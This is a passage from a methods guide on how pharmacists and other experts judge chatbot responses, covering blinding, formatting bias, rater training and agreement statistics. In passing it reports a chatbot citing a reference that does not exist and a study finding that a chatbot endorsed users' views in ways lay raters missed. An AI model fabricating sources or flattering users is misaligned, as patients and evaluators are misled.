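Most questions about medicines need only a few lines of context, covering the user's age, conditions and other medicines, and what they plan to do with the answer. A pharmacist who is not a rater should write or check these lines so that the study does not depend on facts that no real patient would have.

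### Sources that open

The pharmacist needs to be able to open any source that a response cites. *Plausibility as Failure* described evaluators who took dense references as a sign of quality without checking them. Researchers who know the literature may do better, according to results from SciArena, a public platform where users ask questions about scientific papers and choose between two answers with citations.

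Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*SciArena*, 2025) analysed 20,832 votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between the two scores. They added features of the answers to the model. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it won more often than the chatbots' strengths would predict.

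The number of citations had little effect on which answers researchers preferred on SciArena (coefficient 0.039). They favoured answers with supporting citations (0.155) and penalised irrelevant or contradicting ones by about as much (-0.154). On Search Arena, a similar platform for general questions, users rewarded supporting citations (0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) almost equally. The SciArena researchers apparently noticed whether a citation was any good. However, a language model classified the citations, so its mistakes affect the coefficients.

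Opening sources takes time. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts took 45 to 50 minutes when they only ranked three research reports. The work took 90 minutes when they also had to tick irrelevant passages, rate coverage and check five to eight central claims per report against evidence from the cited sources. The responses the pharmacists judge are much shorter, and the pharmacists could check only the claims that would change what the patient does, such as a dose or a warning.

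Each link should open a saved copy of the source beside the response, ideally at the cited passage, because web pages change and the second pharmacist should see what the first one saw. The screen should also mark any source that the hospital could not find. One clinician on MedArena complained that a model had "pulled up a reference which does not exist". Knowing that a reference does not exist is more useful than knowing that a link is broken.

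### The criteria and the answer options

Maria Liakata, who studies language processing, called the question "Which response is better?" rather vague when she commented on the 2023 study for the Science Media Centre. The pharmacists' split over the warfarin answers illustrates the problem. Written criteria leave less room for different readings, but a pharmacist who read them at the start may remember them differently by the sixtieth conversation. The case for keeping the criteria beside every item rests more on this practical reasoning than on experiment.

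Mock and colleagues' review screen is a good recent model. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations against 22 safety criteria, with three clinicians per conversation. For each criterion, they first marked whether it applied, then whether the chatbot had met, partly met or missed it, and cited the messages they relied on. They saw the LLM judge's verdict only after completing these steps, and then recorded whether they agreed with it. They did not know which chatbot they were reviewing or how their colleagues had answered.

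Even with this much structure, agreement among the three clinicians was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha 0.55), and they often disagreed about whether a criterion applied at all. Describing only good and bad responses in a rubric doesn't settle this, so each criterion also needs a sentence explaining when it applies, and the screen needs a "does not apply" button. Otherwise one pharmacist will give full marks for drug interactions when the user takes no other medicine, while her colleague leaves the item blank.

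Judges also need more than two options for the overall choice. MedArena shows the two responses side by side, without model names, as they are being written. The voting buttons, which include a tie and "neither", appear only when both responses are finished. Clinicians can also continue the conversation before voting, in which case the vote covers the whole exchange. They did this in about 20% of cases. SciArena has similar voting options, and its users called 8% of comparisons a tie and 3% "both bad".

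Neither platform has an "outside my expertise" button, and SciArena's own checks suggest that it needs one. Three of the researchers reviewed 150 votes from the scientific community and could not judge 17 because they did not know the topic. A high-street pharmacist may likewise not know enough about chemotherapy to judge responses to a question about it. Without the button, she has to guess or call a tie, and nobody can later distinguish that tie from a real one. The hospital should treat "outside my expertise" votes as missing and send those conversations to another pharmacist.

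### Names and positions

Hiding the chatbots' names is easy, although the hospital also has to search the responses for places where a chatbot names itself or its maker. It is harder to keep judges from working out which chatbot wrote a response. James Davenport, another of the scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought the judges in the 2023 study must have recognised ChatGPT's answers by their length and style.

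Experience with chatbots may make blinding less effective. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, asked 397 people whether a speaker in a recorded conversation was a person or a machine. The researchers had removed recordings in which the machine revealed what it was, and evened out pauses and volume. Listeners most familiar with AI were still right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Recognising a machine by its voice is different from telling two chatbots apart in writing, but a pharmacist who has read 50 short responses from chatbot A and 50 long ones from chatbot B will probably recognise both.

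The hospital can test the blinding at the end by giving each pharmacist 20 responses she has not seen and asking her to sort them into two groups, one for each chatbot. If she gets 18 right, the blinding had failed by then, and her later verdicts may have favoured a chatbot she recognised.

Position is easier to deal with because the order of the two responses can be randomised, as Malaviya and colleagues did for every rater. On SciArena, response A won 9,107 votes and response B won 9,392, so B took 50.8% of the votes that named a winner. That advantage is very small, but position may still have influenced individual users, with some favouring A and others B.

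With only two pharmacists, a habit of choosing the left-hand response could distort the agreement figure. Suppose they see no difference between the responses in 20 conversations and both choose the left one each time. They would agree on all 20 if both saw the same chatbot on the left, and on none if the sides were reversed for one of them, but neither result would reflect the quality of the responses.

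The hospital can detect the habit by using the same order for both pharmacists in 50 conversations and opposite orders in the other 50. Within each half, each chatbot appears on the left equally often. Suppose the habit decides ten conversations in each half, and the pharmacists agree on 32 of the other 40. They will agree on 42 of the 50 conversations shown in the same order, but on only 32 of the 50 shown in opposite orders. A gap of ten conversations suggests that position is influencing the judgements, while a gap of two or three could easily be chance.

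The screen should also hide the other pharmacist's answers, any LLM judge's verdict and the running score. A pharmacist who knows that A is ahead by 30 to 12 may start looking for reasons why.

### Length and formatting

Davenport also noted that the judges' preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% overall to 71.4% for the longer half of the doctors' answers and to 60.2% for the longest quarter. Longer answers may also have come from doctors who took more care, so length may not explain the whole fall. But he gives an example in which the judges seem to have rewarded the wrong thing. A doctor told someone who had swallowed a toothpick that it had probably passed into the intestines. ChatGPT said it was safe to assume the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport thought the doctor's answer was more accurate, but every judge preferred ChatGPT's.

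MedArena offers evidence on several features at once. Wu and colleagues added features of style to a Bradley-Terry model of the clinicians' preferences. In this model, the chance that response A wins is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × d))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is how much more of a feature A's response has, in standard deviations, and g is the coefficient for that feature. The last column of the table uses this formula for two equally strong chatbots, one of which has one standard deviation more of the feature.

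| Feature | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 | 65% |
| Lists | -0.399 | -0.751 to -0.053 | 40% |
| Length | 0.118 | -0.073 to 0.322 | 53% |
| Citations present | 0.113 | -0.096 to 0.316 | 53% |
| Headings | 0.085 | -0.057 to 0.219 | 52% |

Clinicians favoured bold text and disliked lists. The responses they preferred were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804 for the others, but length had no clear effect after the model controlled for the other factors. Wu and colleagues conclude that length did not meaningfully affect how clinicians judged quality.

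That claim is a little too strong. The clinicians' interval for length reaches 0.322, which is above the public Chatbot Arena's coefficient of 0.25. If the two scales are comparable, the clinicians could have had the same bias towards longer responses as the public, and 1,571 votes were too few to show it.

Adjusting for style barely changed the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 between the ratings before and after. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, which would matter to a hospital that planned to buy only the top-ranked model.

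The pharmacists' hospital cannot rely on this kind of adjustment. It has only two chatbots, and B's responses are nearly always longer. If they were longer by the same amount every time, g × d would be the same in every comparison, and there would be no way to separate a preference for length from a preference for B. The difference will vary between conversations, but 100 conversations are enough for only a very rough estimate. So the hospital has to deal with formatting before the pharmacists start judging.

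### Plain text or the product as patients will see it

For SciArena, Zhao and colleagues instructed the models to write plain text, without bold type or bullet points, and used another language model to clean up any remaining formatting. They did not control length. Their coefficient for length was 0.141, lower than on Chatbot Arena (0.25), Vision Arena (0.27) or Search Arena (0.33), which they interpret as a sign of less bias towards length. SciArena's users and questions also differ from those of the other three platforms, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from plain text.

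A judging screen that removes all formatting would hide part of what the hospital is paying for, because patients will read the chatbot's responses. A bold "Do not take ibuprofen" may be the one line that the man with the sore knee remembers. When clinicians on MedArena gave reasons for preferences about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity. Plain text does make sense for a study of which chatbot knows more.

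Reformatting may also put one system at a disadvantage. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the researchers converted reports from six systems to a single format so that experts wouldn't favour a particular style. The experts tended to rank reports from Elicit, a research assistant, lower than the LLM judge's scores would place them. The researchers suspect that their edits were partly responsible, because the reports no longer looked the way Elicit presents them.

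Including Elicit greatly reduced the agreement between the experts' ranking of the systems and the LLM judge's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 with Elicit and 0.70 without it. A laboratory could easily have rejected a useful LLM judge because of how one system's reports looked.

This explanation is only a suspicion, since the experts never ranked the original versions. Elicit's reports also caused disagreement in a separate task, in which the experts and the LLM judge checked whether citations supported each claim in the same set. Excluding Elicit's reports raised agreement on whether claims had full support from 69% to 75%. Layout should matter less in that task, so something else about the reports may have caused the disagreement.

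The hospital should remove differences that patients will never see. Both responses can appear at the same time, in the same font, column width and colours, whatever the speed or design of the chatbots' apps. The hospital should keep the bold type, lists and paragraphs that each chatbot writes, if that chatbot's app will display them. If it converts any formatting, someone has to compare the converted text with the original line by line, because a language model that reformats a list can also omit a dose.

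The hospital can then measure how much formatting matters by having the pharmacists judge 30 of the conversations again in plain text, some weeks later. Suppose Pharmacist 2 prefers B in 20 of them with formatting and in 13 without. Formatting may account for the difference of seven, but she might have changed some verdicts anyway. Only having her judge conversations again with their original formatting can show how many. If B still wins in plain text, the hospital can choose B with more confidence. If A wins, the hospital has to decide, with help from patients, whether B's layout helps patients or only impresses pharmacists.

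### What to record with each verdict

Judges mostly leave an optional box for reasons empty. On MedArena, clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the 1,571 preferences, about 10%. Around a third of these reasons mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Clinicians who wrote a reason may differ from those who didn't, so these shares may not describe the other 90% of preferences. Malaviya and colleagues asked for an explanation with every preference. For the pharmacists, a short list of reasons and one required sentence would be enough.

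The reasons judges give may not show how much formatting affected their choices. One clinician on MedArena wrote "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting", but few people are likely to notice that bold type has influenced them. The reasons are still useful for finding pairs where the pharmacists chose differently because they valued different things.

Confidence ratings help separate close calls from clear ones. When the SciArena researchers reviewed the 133 votes they could judge, they found 98 clearly reasonable and 12 wrong. In the other 23, a different vote would have been just as defensible. Asking the pharmacist to rate each vote as "sure", "fairly sure" or "could go either way" would help identify such cases. Because some people are more confident than others, the analyst should compare each pharmacist's ratings only with her own other ratings.

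The time spent on a comparison can reveal that a pharmacist gave a verdict without reading the responses. Clinicians on MedArena took a median of 55 seconds and an average of 2.5 minutes per comparison, and one in ten took more than 5.5 minutes. By the median lengths above, a typical pair of responses contains about 8,200 characters, or 1,300 words, which most adults would need over five minutes to read. Many of the clinicians must therefore have skimmed, even if they began reading while the models were still generating text. Wu and colleagues instead see the times as a sign of care, since visitors to the public arena usually spend a few seconds.

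Skimming can be enough for an expert who already knows the answer and is looking for one fact, but an expert who skims will miss a wrong dose in the last paragraph. The hospital should record how long the pharmacist spends on each screen, whether she scrolls to the end of both responses, and which sources she opens. It should review verdicts reached in a very short time rather than delete them automatically.

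Finally, each verdict must be stored with the rater's code, the side on which each chatbot appeared, and the verdict's place in the sequence. Analysts need the sides to check whether a rater habitually chooses the response on the left. They also need the sequence to tell whether the ninetieth verdict differs from the tenth because of the conversation or because the pharmacist was tired.

### The pharmacists' screen

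For each of the 100 conversations, the screen would contain the following parts, from top to bottom.

| Part | What the pharmacist sees and does |
|---|---|
| User | Two or three lines, such as "Man, 67, takes warfarin, wants to know what he can take tonight for a sore knee". Both chatbots had the same lines. |
| Conversation | Every earlier message in order, with the user's main request repeated word for word at the end. |
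| Responses | Two responses side by side, labelled "Left" and "Right", in the same font and width, with each chatbot's own bold type, lists and paragraphs. |
| Sources | Links that open a saved copy at the cited passage, and a clear mark on any source that the hospital could not find. |
| Safety of each response | "Could following this advice harm the patient?", answered for each response, with the rubric text alongside and a sentence on when each criterion applies. She marks the words that worry her. |
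| Overall choice | Left is better, right is better, tie, both bad, or outside my expertise. The buttons work only after she has scrolled through both responses and answered the safety questions. |
| Reason and confidence | One reason from a short list, one sentence in her own words, and one of three levels of confidence. |

The pharmacist does not see the chatbots' names, her colleague's answers, an LLM judge's verdict or the score so far. The software decides in advance which response appears on which side. Both pharmacists see the same order in half of the conversations and opposite orders in the other half. The software records each pharmacist's code, the order, the time she spent and the sources she opened.

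In the warfarin conversation, Pharmacist 2 would read that the man wants something for tonight, open B's source on paracetamol and check that it supports the warning. She might still choose B, but the hospital would know that she found both responses safe, that she chose B because of the warning, and that she was only fairly sure. At five minutes a conversation, each pharmacist would need a little over eight hours for all 100. Someone from the hospital should first try the screen on five spare conversations, sitting beside each pharmacist and noting every question the pharmacist asks.

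## Choosing, training and assigning the experts

Trying out the screen may show that one of the pharmacists cannot judge some of the questions. Both hold the same licence, but Pharmacist 2 spent years in a warfarin clinic, while Pharmacist 1 may know more about children's medicines. The hospital therefore needs to assign the pharmacists conversations they can judge, and then make sure they apply the criteria in the same way.

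### Who counts as an expert

A licence is the easiest qualification to check, because the hospital can look a pharmacist up in a public register. The licence shows that she passed her examinations, but not that she has recently dealt with the kind of question in the study. When Mock and colleagues recruited clinicians for their study of chatbots and teenagers, they required both a clinical licence and direct experience of treating adolescents. They interviewed 19 of the more than 100 applicants and hired seven after a paid trial in which applicants wrote scenarios and reviewed each other's. Five more clinicians came from earlier research collaborations.

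The hospital could run a similar trial with ten responses, some of which contain a planted mistake such as a wrong dose. A candidate who misses most of the mistakes should not judge safety, even if she has practised for many years.

Researchers aren't licensed, so studies of research tools choose experts by their degrees and publications. *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written literature surveys, recruited 30 people with doctoral-level expertise across ten disciplines. Biology, physics and psychology had only one expert each, so the expert ranking of systems in each of those disciplines is one person's opinion, and there is no way to tell whether a second expert would have agreed.

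A degree or licence covers a whole field, but a question may concern only a small part of it, so some studies also ask experts how well each question fits their knowledge. The pharmacist could rate each question as within, near or outside her expertise after reading it but before seeing the responses, because a confident response may persuade her that she knows the topic. Her ratings are only her own opinion of her expertise, so the hospital should compare them with how she did on similar questions in the trial.

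### What expertise changes

Older studies of chatbots offer limited guidance, because their experts knew about chatbots rather than medicine or law. In the 2024 study by Finch and colleagues, three developers agreed perfectly about which of two conversations was better overall (alpha 1.00), but two of them judged the same pair of conversations in only 11 cases. Alpha was 0.47 for crowd workers and -0.15 for students who had not taken part in the conversations. Finch and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of 15 chatbots in which users' average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of Amazon employees.

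These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the chatbots made small talk and ordinary users could probably notice most of their faults. Users have more trouble noticing that a sympathetic answer may be doing harm. *What Users Cannot See* examined GPT-5.6's responses to people who had described their troubles online. When both clinically trained raters found that a response endorsed the user's view of events, a majority of lay raters recognised this only 60% of the time. Lay raters correctly identified 86% of the responses that did not endorse the user's view, so they were not simply guessing. They also found the chatbot about equally helpful as a "friend" and as a "therapist", although it endorsed users' views more often as a friend.

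Experts and lay raters may also find different criteria difficult. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, three experts and a group of crowd workers rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 criteria in all. Experts agreed well about visible behaviour, such as giving practical advice (median kappa 0.77), and poorly about whether a response conveyed an understanding of the person's feelings (0.29). Experts' agreement with each other on a criterion correlated only weakly with crowd workers' agreement with them (0.17). A researcher therefore cannot rely on a cheap pilot with crowd workers to find out which criteria experts will disagree about.

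Experts often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts comparing the same reports agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation, where experts can check more of the content, and 0.35 for the arts.

### How deep the expertise should go

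Perhaps these experts disagreed because many of them knew the field but not the specific question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tested whether matching experts more closely to the questions changes their verdicts. The study examined ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer-science questions with an LLM judge that scores AI-written research reports. The researchers hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, at an average of $31 an hour. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics.

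For each question, an expert read reports from three AI systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairwise verdicts, which the researchers compared with the LLM judge's scores in three settings.

| Setting | How experts got their questions | Pairs | Agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random, with two experts for each question | 600 | 51.6% |
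| Near-expert | Four experts each took five existing questions that they had marked as within or near their field | 60 | 65.0% |
| Deep-expert | All five experts each wrote five questions on a topic they knew intimately | 75 | 57.3% |

In the random setting, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, if a tie from one and a preference from the other counts as a disagreement. The paper's figure with half credit for such cases is 82.9%, but even half credit for every disagreement would give only 77.5%, so the calculation must have differed from the description.

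Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing. It was 73.1% when they compared one of the best systems with the worst, and 55.3% when they compared the two best. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reports were similar rather than that the experts judged poorly.

The researchers conclude that the LLM judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. Their main comparison is too small to establish this. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference between 65.0% and 57.3% is

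√(0.65 × 0.35 / 60 + 0.573 × 0.427 / 75) ≈ 0.084

or 8.4 percentage points, while the gap itself is 7.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -9 to +24 points, so the judge could match deep experts slightly better than near-experts, or far worse. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the researchers would have needed about 620 pairs in each setting.

The pairs are not independent, because three come from each question. An expert who ranks one report last decides two of the three verdicts. With only 20 questions in one setting and 25 in the other, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

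The settings also differed in ways other than depth of expertise. The mathematician took part in the deep-expert setting but not the near-expert one, and the deep experts wrote their own questions instead of choosing real users' questions. The researchers also replaced Elicit, which they could not access, with another system, Falcon. But this change probably doesn't explain the lower agreement. Leaving Elicit out of the random setting raised agreement with the LLM judge from 51.6% to 58.9%, so its absence should have raised the deep experts' agreement too, unless Falcon's reports caused similar problems.

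When experts assessed separate qualities, agreement with the judge was higher for deep experts on which passages were relevant (54.7% against 43.3%) but lower on whether citations fully supported the claims (53.3% against 63.3%).

A follow-up provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers showed the experts 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the LLM judge about relevance. The two groups kept their own answers about equally often, but near-experts switched to the judge's answer more often than deep experts did (p = 0.004). That calculation treats the 151 cases as independent, although they come from 20 reports and no more than five people. The deep experts had also written the questions, which could have made them reluctant to accept the judge's view of what is relevant.

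A better test would have near-experts and deep experts judge the same reports on the same questions. Without such a test, the hospital can choose experts according to what it wants to find out. If it wants to know whether patients on warfarin will come to harm, it needs pharmacists who treat such patients, because they know which omissions matter. For advice about hay fever, any practising pharmacist is probably qualified enough.

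### Training, step by step

Training starts with a pilot, in which a few experts try the draft criteria on conversations that the main study will not use. The pilot is meant to find faults in the criteria rather than in the experts. Mock and colleagues began with clinicians' notes on 72 scenarios and needed 11 rounds of review, discussion and scoring to reach their 22 criteria.

Next, the experts each judge the same practice items on their own. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, two raters scored the same ten responses on scales from 0 to 3. They then discussed every difference of two points or more, and checked whether either of them was consistently too strict or lenient. Nobody graded the raters on this round, so they had little reason to hide confusion.

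The experts should give these scores before they talk to each other, so that the hospital can see how far apart they were. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five conversations with a voice assistant, then discussed their disagreements one criterion at a time with a moderator. They left the descriptions in the rubric unchanged and kept only informal notes of what they had agreed, so a fourth rater who read the rubric would not know all the rules the others were following.

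The hospital should instead add each decision to the rubric, along with the conversation that prompted it. For example, the pharmacists might decide that a response can count as safe without a paracetamol warning if it tells the patient to ring the warfarin clinic first. Anyone can then see the rule and object to it.

The experts then use the revised rubric to judge a new set of practice items, because reusing the old ones would partly test whether they remember the discussion. Agreement may not improve steadily. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled signs of psychological defence in supportive conversations over four rounds of ten conversations, with a meeting after each round. Kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.43 after a change in procedure, then rose to 0.64 and 0.67. It was 0.64 in the main study, so most of the improvement lasted. But during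 the main study both annotators also had suggestions from the same software, which may have made their answers more similar.

Researchers have to decide in advance when to stop training, because a pair that keeps discussing and retrying may eventually reach almost any target. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators practised on one example, froze the guidelines, and separately labelled 120 records of AI agents at work. They agreed only 65% of the time on one of the three criteria. They labelled that criterion once more, still separately, and stopped at 74% agreement.

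*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, was similarly strict. The researchers set minimum alpha values of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance, and reported that their experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. Such a result is more useful than a higher figure from a fifth round of training, because it shows how hard the task is.

In the main study the experts work alone, and their standards may change with practice, even without further training. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared people's labels for techniques of social influence before and after labelling a larger set. They became faster, and alpha rose slightly among experts, from 0.38 to 0.41, but stayed at 0.29 among non-experts.

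To check for drift, two experts can judge some of the same items throughout the study. In *SciEval* (2026), an evaluation of school science lessons, training raised kappa from 0.23 to 0.72. The coders then judged 24 of the 221 lessons in the main study twice, with a kappa of 0.86.

This check fails if both experts drift in the same direction, but items with known answers can catch that. The plan for *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a test of translation into two Namibian languages, is to include five to ten known good and bad translations in every session. The hospital could include one response with a planted mistake in each session and check whether any pharmacist starts to miss these mistakes.

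### Six clinicians and 90 conversations

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used most of these steps in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They were testing VERA-MH, a rubric and LLM judge for assessing how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. Language models played the users in 90 simulated conversations, 30 with each of three chatbots. They limited each conversation to 20 turns and 4,000 words so that clinicians would need a similar amount of time for each.

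Six licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the conversations after training and practice. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot they were reading. The researchers rotated the clinicians between conversations.

The clinicians filled in a 30-item form for each conversation, in which each item described a specific behaviour, such as failing to ask about suicidal thoughts. The items determined a rating for each of five aspects of safety, from noticing the risk to guiding the user towards human help, with the most serious problem on the form deciding the rating. Ratings ranged from "best practice" to "high potential for harm", with a middle rating for flawed behaviour that was unlikely to hurt the user. A fourth rating was for aspects that did not apply to the conversation.

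Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. But in 63 of the 229 disagreements between two clinicians, the ratings were at opposite ends of the scale, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the scoring rule lets a single item move a rating from the top to the bottom. If the pharmacists used the same rule, a disagreement caused by one missed warning would look as serious as one caused by completely different views of the response.

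The researchers calculated alpha after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after 90. These figures are cumulative, which makes a decline look smaller than it is. If alpha behaved like a simple average, it would have been about 0.75 for both the second and third sets. The clinicians also rated a different chatbot in each set, so a lower alpha could reflect either drift or a chatbot that was harder to judge.

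A larger concern is that all six raters worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. The company also paid for the study, and Bentley and colleagues were all employees who held equity in it. One of the six raters had helped write the profiles of the simulated users. The researchers excluded that person's answers about how realistic the users were, but kept their safety ratings.

The chatbots came from OpenAI and Google, so the clinicians had no obvious reason to favour one of them. But colleagues at one company share procedures for handling suicide risk, which could make their ratings similar regardless of the rubric. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it is unknown whether clinicians without such intensive training and feedback would agree as closely.

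### Whether training manufactures agreement

An experiment with researchers as raters suggests this worry is justified. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers develop separate guidelines for judging chatbot replies. All six pairs started from the same short definitions of what made a reply appropriate, informative or humanlike.

In each round, the two members of a pair judged 50 replies separately on a five-point scale, then discussed their disagreements for up to 30 minutes in a recorded meeting. Two pairs had to judge the same 50 replies again, in a new order, until their average kappa reached 0.7. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion. Every researcher then judged a set of 400 replies.

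Both pairs that judged the same replies repeatedly reached an agreement of 0.7, but their agreement dropped when they first moved to new replies. None of the other four pairs reached 0.7. The first two pairs may therefore have agreed partly because they remembered what they had decided about particular replies.

Researchers also agreed more with their own partner than with members of other pairs. In the recordings, one pair judged how much information a reply contained by how specific it was, while another used its length and correctness. Both rules are reasonable, but people who have learned different ones will disagree, which helps explain the lower agreement between pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, where courts in different countries develop different rules from their own precedents.

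They then gave the guidelines to crowd workers. The table shows average agreement for the guidelines from the four pairs that moved on to new replies each time.

| | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers with the same guidelines | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers with different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Agreement on appropriateness hardly fell, because all the pairs had independently decided to ask whether the reply made sense in context. For the other two qualities, much of the agreement depended on which pair's guidelines the workers used.

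Agreement after training can still be useful. If pharmacists learn to check every answer about warfarin for a bleeding warning, they will agree more while judging something that matters to patients. Lee and colleagues deliberately kept their definitions simple, and their raters were co-authors judging everyday conversation. Pharmacists share a professional education and published guidance on drug interactions, so they have less room to invent their own rules. But even a high alpha from one panel does not show that another panel would reach the same verdicts.

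The hospital can test this by training a second panel separately. Pharmacists 3 and 4, from a different hospital, would get the same written rubric but a different trainer, and would not talk to the first two. All four would then judge the same 100 conversations. Suppose Pharmacists 1 and 2 agree on 80 of them, and Pharmacists 3 and 4 agree on 78. If pairs made up of one pharmacist from each panel agree on 77 on average, the written rubric is enough to produce the agreement. If those pairs agree on only 60, each panel has probably developed its own rules, and the hospital should look for them in the training notes.

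Adding one new annotator costs less than recruiting a second panel, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), exact agreement fell to 39% when a new annotator joined for the third round. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30% and 25%. The new annotator may have needed more training, or the other two may have settled on an unusually high threshold for stigma during their discussions. A second panel, fully and separately trained, would help distinguish between these explanations.

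Another option is to compare the raters with outside experts before and after training, as *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) did with seven annotators. If training makes the raters agree more with each other but no more with the outside experts, it has probably taught them a habit particular to their group.

### Who judges which conversations

Two pharmacists can each judge all the conversations in a set of 100, but in a larger study researchers have to decide how many conversations need a second opinion. Suppose the hospital later collects 300 conversations and has four pharmacists. Having two pharmacists judge every conversation would require 600 verdicts, while having a second pharmacist judge only 60 of them would require 360.

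Sixty conversations are enough for a rough estimate of agreement. If the pharmacists agree on 75% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 86%. With 30 conversations, it would run from about 60% to 90%, which could mean anything from poor to excellent agreement.

Some researchers choose a percentage instead. The plan for *Qistas* (2026), a test of fairness in language models, has two people check 15% of one type of item, 25% of another and all of a third. The 15% can fall to 10% once the raters agree well enough. At 25 judgements an hour, the full plan for twelve systems would still take about 576 hours of rating. A percentage that suits such a large study may be too low for the hospital, since 10% of 300 conversations is only 30.

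The hospital should choose the shared conversations at random and not tell the pharmacists which ones they are. A small random sample can still be unrepresentative. In the Redpine evaluation, all the experts labelled the same 22 questions, and the product improved answers by 24.9 points according to their labels. But the product did unusually well on these questions. An LLM judge put the improvement at 29.9 points for the 22 questions and only 10.0 points for all 179. Adjusting for this reduced the experts' estimate to 15.5 points, with a confidence interval from -1.9 to 33.0.

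A second verdict also makes the combined judgement more reliable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) includes an analysis of human ratings of how appropriate language learners' responses were. The variance due to real differences between responses was 0.871, and the variance due to raters' differing reactions and other error was 0.391. The reliability of an average over n raters is then

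0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391 / n)

which gives 0.69 for one rater, 0.82 for two and 0.87 for three. The second rater adds more than the third. A laboratory building an answer key may still want three, so that a majority can settle most disagreements.

The hospital should also rotate the pairs. Four pharmacists can form six pairs, and each pair could judge ten of the 60 shared conversations. Each pharmacist would then judge 30 shared conversations and 60 others. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used a similar scheme for 60 AI-written interpretations of interviews. Three of four raters judged each interpretation, so each rater judged 45.

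If Pharmacists 1 and 2 judged one batch and Pharmacists 3 and 4 judged another, the hospital could not tell whether lower ratings came from stricter pharmacists or worse responses. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that giving separate batches to separate groups of raters adds variation, so a study needs more judgements to reach a reliable conclusion. The hospital should break the rotation only for questions that some pharmacists cannot judge, such as those about chemotherapy.

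When experts compare two chatbots side by side, every session includes both. When they rate one response at a time, the researcher has to mix the systems deliberately. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated 10 to 20 conversations from one chatbot at a time, so a clinician's bad day could have lowered the ratings of just one chatbot. Long runs from one chatbot may also make its style easier to recognise. Each expert should see the items in a different random order, as in the study of voice assistants, so that tired raters are not always judging the same conversations.

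The right length for a session depends on the material. Ranking three long research reports, as in the ScholarQA-CS2 study, could fill a whole session. At five minutes a conversation, a pharmacist could judge ten in 50 minutes and finish the original 100 in ten sessions. A cautious start would be two sessions a day, with a long break between them and none after a night shift. The hospital can then compare the first three conversations of each session with the last three. If a pharmacist speeds up, calls more ties or misses more planted mistakes towards the end, her sessions are too long.

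## Measuring agreement between experts

Both pharmacists judge each of the 100 conversations. The table below shows an invented result, with Pharmacist 1's verdicts in the rows and Pharmacist 2's in the columns. For example, both preferred A in 40 conversations. "Both bad" counts as a tie, and neither pharmacist marked any conversation as outside her expertise.

| | Pharmacist 2: A better | Pharmacist 2: tie | Pharmacist 2: B better | Total |
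|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist 1: A better | 40 | 6 | 6 | 52 |
| Pharmacist 1: tie | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Pharmacist 1: B better | 6 | 4 | 22 | 32 |
| Total | 52 | 16 | 32 | 100 |

Each pharmacist preferred A in 52 conversations, preferred B in 32 and called 16 ties. Although their totals were identical, they preferred different chatbots in 12 conversations, and in another 20 one of them called a tie while the other had a preference.

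### One table, several figures

The hospital could summarise this table with any of the following figures.

| Measure | Agreement expected by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | not used | 68% |
| Cohen's kappa | 39.8% | 0.47 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 53.3% | 0.53 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (nominal) | 39.5% | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 30.1% | 0.54 |
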